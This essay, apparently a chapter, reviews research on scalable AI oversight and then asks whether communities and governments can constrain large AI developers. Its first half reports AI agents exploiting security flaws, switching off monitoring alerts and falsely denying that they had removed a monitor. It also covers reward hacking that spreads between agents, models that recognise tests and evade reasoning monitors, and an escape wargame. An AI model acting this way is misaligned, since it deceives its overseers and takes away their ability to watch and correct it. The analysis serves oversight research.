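A judge is tested harder in training than when it reviews finished work, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves, including its mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

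Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained a model on the correct answers.

Accuracy staying near its peak matters more than the gain of two percentage points, because on a task with no answer key, a developer could not see accuracy falling and would not know when to stop training. In early debate trials, however, the critic soon won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. The limit kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake.

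### Judges who expect the AI to be right

People who supervise a very capable system have good reason to expect it to be right, and this expectation can distort their judgement through confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies of how this bias affects AI-assisted judging. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

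The first study tested 192 participants on difficult questions, 75% of which GPT-4 answered correctly. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

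Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Some of that success probably came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but that advantage shrinks as models improve. A method of oversight therefore has to do better than trusting the model, which would have given the right answer three times out of four in the first study.

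### How success depends on the capability gap

The capability gap is how far the supervised system's ability exceeds its supervisor's. To measure its effect, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, which chess players know as a measure of strength. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then:

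chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Each AI system has a general rating, taken from a public website where people compare systems' answers, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. The researchers model a game rating as flat until a system is capable enough to play at all, then rising in a straight line with general ability, and levelling off once the system plays perfectly. The line can be steeper for Guard or for Houdini, so greater capability may help one side more.

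The researchers tried four games:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
- **Debate:** a judge tries to pick the correct side.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model plants a hidden fault in a program, and another inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

Greater capability sometimes helped the overseer more than the side trying to escape oversight. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. In Mafia, capability improved detection more than deception. Backdoor Code was more worrying because capability helped the attacker more. Even there, more capable models were mainly better at producing faults that worked, and those faults were no harder to detect than the working faults of less capable models.

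Engels and colleagues then used these results to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. For a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, with the best number of steps, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Estimated success generally fell as the gap grew. Debate's much higher figure is misleading, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

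These figures are not forecasts for a real company. The researchers measured single contests and used the results to calculate how whole chains would perform. The models were from around 2024, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. A developer can also choose a smaller gap, for instance by releasing models in smaller steps and having each model check the next. Still, a 10% success rate would be unacceptable for any system that could do irreversible harm, and the developer would need strong evidence that its own check was far better.

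### Why more steps do not always help

An invented example shows how nesting works. Suppose an overseer has a 300-point advantage over an equally capable system, because finding a violation is easier than hiding one. Each point of general ability adds one point to a system's rating, whether it is overseeing or being overseen. The system to be controlled is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

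In a single step, the gap of 400 outweighs the advantage of 300, so the overseer is 100 points behind. With two equal steps, the gap at each step is 200, so the overseer is 100 points ahead each time. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

| Steps | Gap at each step | H − G | Chance at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
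| 1 | 400 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 10<sup>0.25</sup>) = 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | −100 | 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−0.25</sup>) = 64% | 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% |
| 4 | 100 | −200 | 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>) = 76% | 0.76<sup>4</sup> = 33% |

Smaller steps are easier, but the chain then needs more of them, and each one can fail. Even with no gap, an overseer with a 300-point advantage wins only 85% of the time, so a long enough chain will almost certainly fail somewhere. With ten steps, the chance of success is 13%.

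The overseer's advantage matters much more than the number of steps. With no advantage, oversight would succeed 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. With an advantage of 800 points, it would succeed 94% of the time with two steps. Researchers would therefore gain more by making violations easier to detect than by adding steps.

The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent. But a system that passes an inadequate check becomes the next overseer, so its faults may affect every later step.

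### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A company could instead have several AI systems check the same action, so that only one of them has to notice a problem. This helps if they miss different things. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how far 15 models made different mistakes when judging whether statements were true.

Suppose one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false statements and another accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false statements. If the weaker checker also makes every mistake the better one makes, both will accept 5%, and adding the weaker checker catches no false statements that the better one missed.

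Companies may not be able to avoid this just by choosing models from different developers. In the experiment, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading their internal activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The accuracy of each checker mattered more than its family. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine leading AI judges together provided about as much independent information as two.

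*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) also proves that when judges are stacked, a judge that sees only the text passed on by the previous judge cannot get more detailed information about the facts than the previous judge had. A checker with a different source of information, such as the human in the X-ray experiments, is more useful.

### Adjusting the strictness of a check

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use several weak overseers in a different way. The overseers do not have to agree on the best action. Each scores how a proposed action compares with a safe default, such as doing nothing, and the more the scores differ from those for the default, the larger the penalty on the action. The system then adjusts the weight of this penalty, its level of caution, after every action:

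new caution = old caution + step size × (violation − target rate)

Here "violation" is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5%, each violation raises caution by 0.95 of a step and each safe action lowers it by 0.05 of a step. These changes cancel out when there is one violation for every 19 safe actions, which is the 5% target.

On a modified set of programming tasks, weaker overseers kept the violation rate of a stronger agent, which researchers had deliberately made harmful, close to the target. This is one of the more encouraging results for scalable oversight, and the guarantee holds even if circumstances change. But the system can learn only from detected violations, so undetected ones would make it less cautious. A low average rate also offers little protection if a single violation could be catastrophic.

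### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

Incidents show what happens when companies rely on the checks they have. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. A monitoring tool had alerted the company on 27 June. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

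An automated check raised an alarm eleven days before the main attack. OpenAI might have prevented some of the damage if people had acted on the alarm. A more capable monitor would not necessarily have helped. The company has since begun to examine its agents' written reasoning, tools and actions more closely.

OpenAI also slowed its training of new models. In August, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had paused training its next model, Astra, for two weeks, and a larger training run was still on hold while the company added safeguards.

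ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in October in which agents weakened the monitoring itself. On 3 October, one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Another, discovered three days later, removed a monitoring connection from a program and then falsely told its user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

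OpenAI's AI agents weakened its internal monitoring system while doing internal coding work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The incidents were not among the company's most severe. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. It is developing tests for this behaviour and trying to make monitoring harder to disable. Whatever the cause, an agent should not have permission to change the system that monitors it, and there should be an independent record of what it did, not just its own account.

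Monitoring can also detect a problem too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action.

### Written reasoning as a warning sign

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model reached its decision, from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the text to detect bad behaviour. A company needs evidence for both.

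A developer can easily damage this source of evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting only the shortcuts it discussed would have concluded that training was working well.

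OpenAI has also accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability. Both companies try to avoid such grading. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. Readable reasoning is one such property.

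### Models that recognise a test

Good results on tests of a model's behaviour are weaker evidence that it behaves well in ordinary use if the model can tell that it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, from November 2026, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These results do not show that the model behaves worse in ordinary use.

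Gemini 4 Argon provides more reassuring evidence. Dragan and Popa report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The sabotage results are weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. The weapons-risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on such evaluation awareness and on deliberate underperformance.

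### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies usually test one agent at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

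In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Catching the cheating was not enough to stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and the team's record labelled nearly all of them as rejected. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in that record went on to cheat. A company that measured only how often its reviewer caught cheating would miss this effect.

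Some simple measures worked better. When one teammate cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on their next problem, but this effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Companies could therefore try removing rejected work from shared records and restarting agents that have seen it.

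The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments show that testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem, but not how often such outbreaks occur in real companies, because they covered only programming problems and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

### Found and corrected, or falling behind

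An optimist can point out that people discovered all these failures. OpenAI investigated the breach, published its findings, paused training and strengthened its monitoring. Google noticed its mistaken penalty and explained it publicly. Some models do very well in tests, and training with a critic protects a weak judge. On this view, AI oversight is developing the way aviation safety did, with each accident leading to better safeguards.

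A pessimist will reply that the public can only hear about failures that somebody found. OpenAI's alarm went off in time, but the company did not prevent the breach. Three months later, its agents were weakening the monitors. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so the evidence for their good behaviour may be getting weaker as companies rely on it more.

In 2026, companies could still find serious misbehaviour and respond to it, so oversight has not become useless. But that is no reason to be confident that they will find the next failure before it does damage, and correcting a failure afterwards is not enough if the harm is permanent. It is unclear whether detection is falling behind, because a rise in published incidents could mean that agents misbehave more, that more agents are in use, or that companies are looking harder.

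### What measurement would decide

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve. A company could improve its monitors every year and still see the gap grow if its agents took on riskier work faster than the monitors improved. Counting monitors or hours of human review cannot show whether the gap is growing.

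A better measure would be the share of violations that a company's current checks catch, recorded for each new model. Researchers could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in ordinary work, as Anthropic did in its test of reviewers. They would keep the tasks and the false-alarm rate the same across models, and record the time from the action to the alarm and from the alarm to an effective response. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly recommends matched comparisons to test whether oversight still works after a system is revised.

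Oversight would be keeping up if, over several generations of models, the newest checks caught a steady or growing share of the newest models' violations and people responded before the damage was done. A shrinking share would mean it was falling behind. Also running last year's check on this year's model would show how quickly checks go out of date.

Planted violations can't reveal everything, because a capable model might recognise them. Companies also need to estimate how many real violations nobody has found. Ecologists face a similar problem in counting the fish in a lake, so they mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

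Suppose an automated monitor finds 40 real violations in a month of logs, a separate team of auditors finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The auditors found half of the monitor's 40, so they probably found about half of all violations. Their list has 30, so the total is about 60. Together the two lists contain 50 different violations, so about 10 remain undiscovered.

This estimate is too low if the monitor and the auditors tend to miss the same things, as AI checkers often do. The auditors should therefore use different evidence from the monitor. If the monitor reads an agent's reasoning, for example, the auditors could compare the files, accounts and servers that changed with those the agent was allowed to change.

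## Whether communities can influence the largest AI developers

Measuring oversight at the largest AI developers requires their cooperation, because only they can plant test violations in their agents' work or show auditors their logs. The tribes that own the station Te Hiku Media also control its speech model, so they don't depend on another developer's cooperation. Critics of community-led governance object that this works only on a small scale. A community can govern its own model, but a few companies build systems that affect everyone, and they don't need the community's consent.

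Outsiders have some leverage over an AI company because its computers need land and electricity, and it has to obey courts and governments. The objection would be strong if the company needed nothing from anyone else.

### Voting against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose the more restrictive option in 40, as Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports for the election tracker Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. The 40 results vary greatly in force:

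| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned large ones, or nearly all | 12 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Refused to open particular land to data centres | 5 |
| Set conditions, such as zoning rules, a public vote on big projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected the terms of a village's negotiations with a developer | 1 |
| Gave an opinion with no legal force | 9 |

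Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). That limit is low, since a three-level data centre under construction in Vernon, California, is about twice that size.

None of the measures regulates what an AI model may do. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks, and a town that keeps out a data centre has no say over a model the company trains elsewhere. The votes could still slow AI development by limiting computing power, as some people want, but residents were not voting on whether to slow it.

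Local ballots on data centers gave people a way to act. *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities* (Thornton, 2026) quotes the political scientist Megan Mullin, who describes local ballots as a tool people can use when they feel helpless about larger forces. Campaign money did not stop the restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that a network of pro-AI campaign groups, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the midterm elections and achieved little.

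### Whether construction stops or moves

Developers have cancelled at least $260 billion of US data centre projects in 2026 after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). They cancelled about half the projects that met such opposition this year. The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI this year, but the two totals are not directly comparable because the cost of a cancelled project would have been spread over several years. Some of the cancelled projects might also have failed without opposition.

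Estimates also differ widely. For the third quarter alone, Heatmap counts about $130 billion in cancellations, while *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for halted investments. Many developers never disclose what a project would cost, so any total is uncertain.

A cancelled project can also reappear nearby. In Boulder City, Nevada, the planning commission voted 6 to 1 in May against a data centre on city land. In June, the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the project on 88.5 acres of public land close by, and in July the developer withdrew its request to the city. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, uses the case to argue that projects are moving to places where people cannot refuse them. In November, the city's voters also rejected data centres in part of the Eldorado Valley, but the project on federal land no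 longer depended on their approval.

That project moved because the city refused it, and national environmental law may still stop it. An appeals board found that federal regulators had probably broken that law, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

Kump describes other ways around local opposition. A 2025 law in West Virginia exempts certified data centres from county and municipal rules, including those on zoning and noise. In Louisiana, Meta is building a campus worth more than $50 billion in a parish where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty. Many people there want it, and it would be condescending to assume they were forced to agree, but a poor parish has less bargaining power than a rich suburb.

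State governments are harder for developers to avoid than towns. Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that New York imposed a one-year moratorium in July. The incoming governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to stop approvals until the legislature passes protections. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) writes that governors elected in November could pause 41% of the country's planned data centres. Thomas expects the boom to continue, but with pauses in some of the largest markets and new rules across the country.

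Opposition to data centres may already have changed how OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, behaves. Kump describes OpenAI's new terms for data centres, under which it pays for upgrades to the electricity grid and signs no secret deals with local officials. In July, OpenAI cancelled a non-disclosure agreement with a county in Georgia. These concessions help people who live near data centres but do not benefit ChatGPT's users.

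### The suit to stop the most advanced models

Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI.

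The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge order a business to stop practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), from a little-known blog, reports that the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. The plaintiffs quote the companies' executives on the danger and argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products as inevitable.

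By mid-November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. The plaintiffs face two obvious difficulties. Private parties can sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, though in 2023 California's highest court counted staff time that a doctors' association had spent countering an insurer's policy as such a loss. The plaintiffs also have to persuade a judge to halt a line of research that no statute specifically forbids, and a judge may well think the legislature should decide that.

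A narrower victory seems more plausible. If the court rejects the companies' first attempts to have the case dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, such as unpublished safety tests. A judge might also restrict one dangerous use without stopping all development. So far, the suit has not changed what the companies do.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Two of the defendants have agreed to give outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

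OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

This is an improvement on a company that evaluates itself in private. An inspector who works inside the company can see problems before a model is released and compare the company's public statements with its internal records. The power to redact is reasonable if it covers passwords or instructions for an attack. It becomes a problem if the company also decides what counts as confidential, because outsiders cannot judge material they have not seen. Publishing the number of redactions, with a reason for each, would help.

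METR can publish a damning report but has no power to stop a release. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners represent a government that can punish the bank.

The four organisations are technical specialists, and none represents an affected community. Their expertise suits them to testing whether a model evades its monitors, but they are less well placed to notice when a model gives bad advice in a minority language or makes a benefits office harder to deal with. Patients, workers or speakers of that language could help choose what the inspectors examine, without needing access to the model's code.

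### Orders and promises from governments

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had promised only a voluntary framework for early government access to models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

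No town or non-profit has done anything comparable. But the public had no visible part in it, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. People who don't know what test a model has to pass cannot judge whether officials used the power well.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems that surpass people. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easy to check whether the companies keep their word. However,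 the companies will hire the auditors themselves, a month before the standards are due, and Laux warns that an auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to go easy on the client.

International promises are even weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* describes the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The signatories, who include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

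Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will seek the Compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so a slow negotiation could delay binding rules in Britain.

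| Source of leverage | Legal force | Effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans and pauses | Binding, but only within the area | Contributed to cancelled and relocated projects |
| California lawsuit | Binding if a judge makes an order | None yet |
| Inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Rests on agreements with the companies | Outsiders can examine models and publish |
| US export controls | Binding | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days |
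| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies accepted deadlines |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Companies promised tests and alerts |
| Manchester Compact | Only a proposal | None yet |

### Whether governments or organised publics come first

Some people conclude that only national governments can restrain the largest developers. A government can inspect a company against its will, control the sale of chips and keep a model off the market. If Ohio's towns refuse a data centre, the company can build in West Virginia, but it cannot as easily leave the country where its staff, investors and customers are. People who want a prohibition on superintelligence need governments for the same reason.

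Others reply that governments rarely act until organised citizens make it politically risky not to. The history of data centres supports them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links November's results to years of work by Black environmental organisers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled early in 2026, and that legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums. New York's pause and Hinojosa's promise came later. In Georgia, anger about electricity bills helped Democrats win two seats on the state's utility commission in 2025, and they took control of it this November.

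The order of events doesn't prove that local groups caused all of this. Democrats did well across the country, and Ruddock points out that statewide victories rarely depend on one issue. The export controls on Anthropic also fit awkwardly with the view that public pressure comes first, because the government acted without any visible popular campaign.

People organise most easily against things they can see. A data centre has an address and may raise its neighbours' bills, so they know whom to blame and which meeting to attend. Because a training run has no neighbours or public hearing, success against data centres is weak evidence that citizens could win similar fights over what models do, unless governments first force companies to disclose more about those models.

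Local knowledge strengthens the case for involving communities even when a government makes the decision. Te Hiku's specialists noticed a spelling fault that a falling error rate had hidden. A national auditor who didn't know the dialect would probably have approved the model. Local knowledge has limits, though. Residents of Boulder City can judge how a data centre would affect their water supply, but they have no special insight into whether a model can evade its monitors.

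### How the levels could work together

In *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform*, LeRoy (2026) wants states to require full disclosure of a data centre project before local officials zone land or award tax breaks. Communities could then organise before the decision instead of learning about it afterwards. Kump proposes minimum terms that apply everywhere, so that companies cannot just pick the county with the weakest rules.

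Defenders of local control object that lobbyists will help write any statewide standard, and West Virginia's law shows that a state can deny counties a say. The statewide standard should therefore be a minimum that towns are free to exceed. Some projects would still move to less strict towns, but the basic protections would apply there too.

A similar division of work is possible for models. National law could require the largest developers to admit inspectors, report serious incidents and pause a release if an inspector finds a specified danger. Communities could choose some of the subjects for inspection and file complaints that the regulator must answer. Countries could use international agreements to share warnings and, if governments ever accept verification, to check compliance with common limits.

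Suppose a patients' group finds that a medical chatbot repeatedly tells people with poor English to wait when they need a doctor. Suppose also that the group can send these cases to a regulator, which has thirty days to investigate or explain why it won't. An inspector tests the model in several languages and confirms the fault. The regulator then orders the developer to fix it or withdraw the chatbot from that use, and warns other countries. The inspector might never have thought of the problem without the group's reports, and the group cannot see inside the model, so it relies on the regulator to confirm the fault and order a fix.

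The arrangement would fail if the regulator could ignore the patients or the company could refuse the inspector. It would also need to fund groups without lawyers or technical staff. Otherwise, large organisations would file most of the complaints.

### What would count as real influence

Researchers can judge a community's influence by whether a company did something it would otherwise have avoided, and whether the change lasted. To do this, they need a record of what the company intended before people objected. A seat on a panel or a signature on a pledge is poor evidence of influence.

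For data centres, researchers could compare what companies build with the plans they had published before November 2026. Suppose developers cancel 10 gigawatts of capacity in states that pause construction and build 8 gigawatts more than planned in other states. Opponents would have protected their own areas but reduced total capacity by only 2 gigawatts. If the actual net reduction were close to zero, the votes would have changed where data centres were built, and perhaps on what terms, but not the total capacity. Researchers would also have to count construction abroad and allow for companies that changed their plans for other reasons.

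For models, convincing evidence might be that a company postponed a release because of an inspector's unfavourable report or changed a product because of a court order. This would show community influence only if the affected people had raised the problem or set the standard. The patients' complaint would count as evidence of community influence if the developer fixed the chatbot and a later inspection found that the fix still worked.

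The closest real example of community influence on one of the largest developers is modest. After its experiment with a publicly written constitution, Anthropic gave Claude one new principle, on disability rights, but it could have chosen to adopt none.
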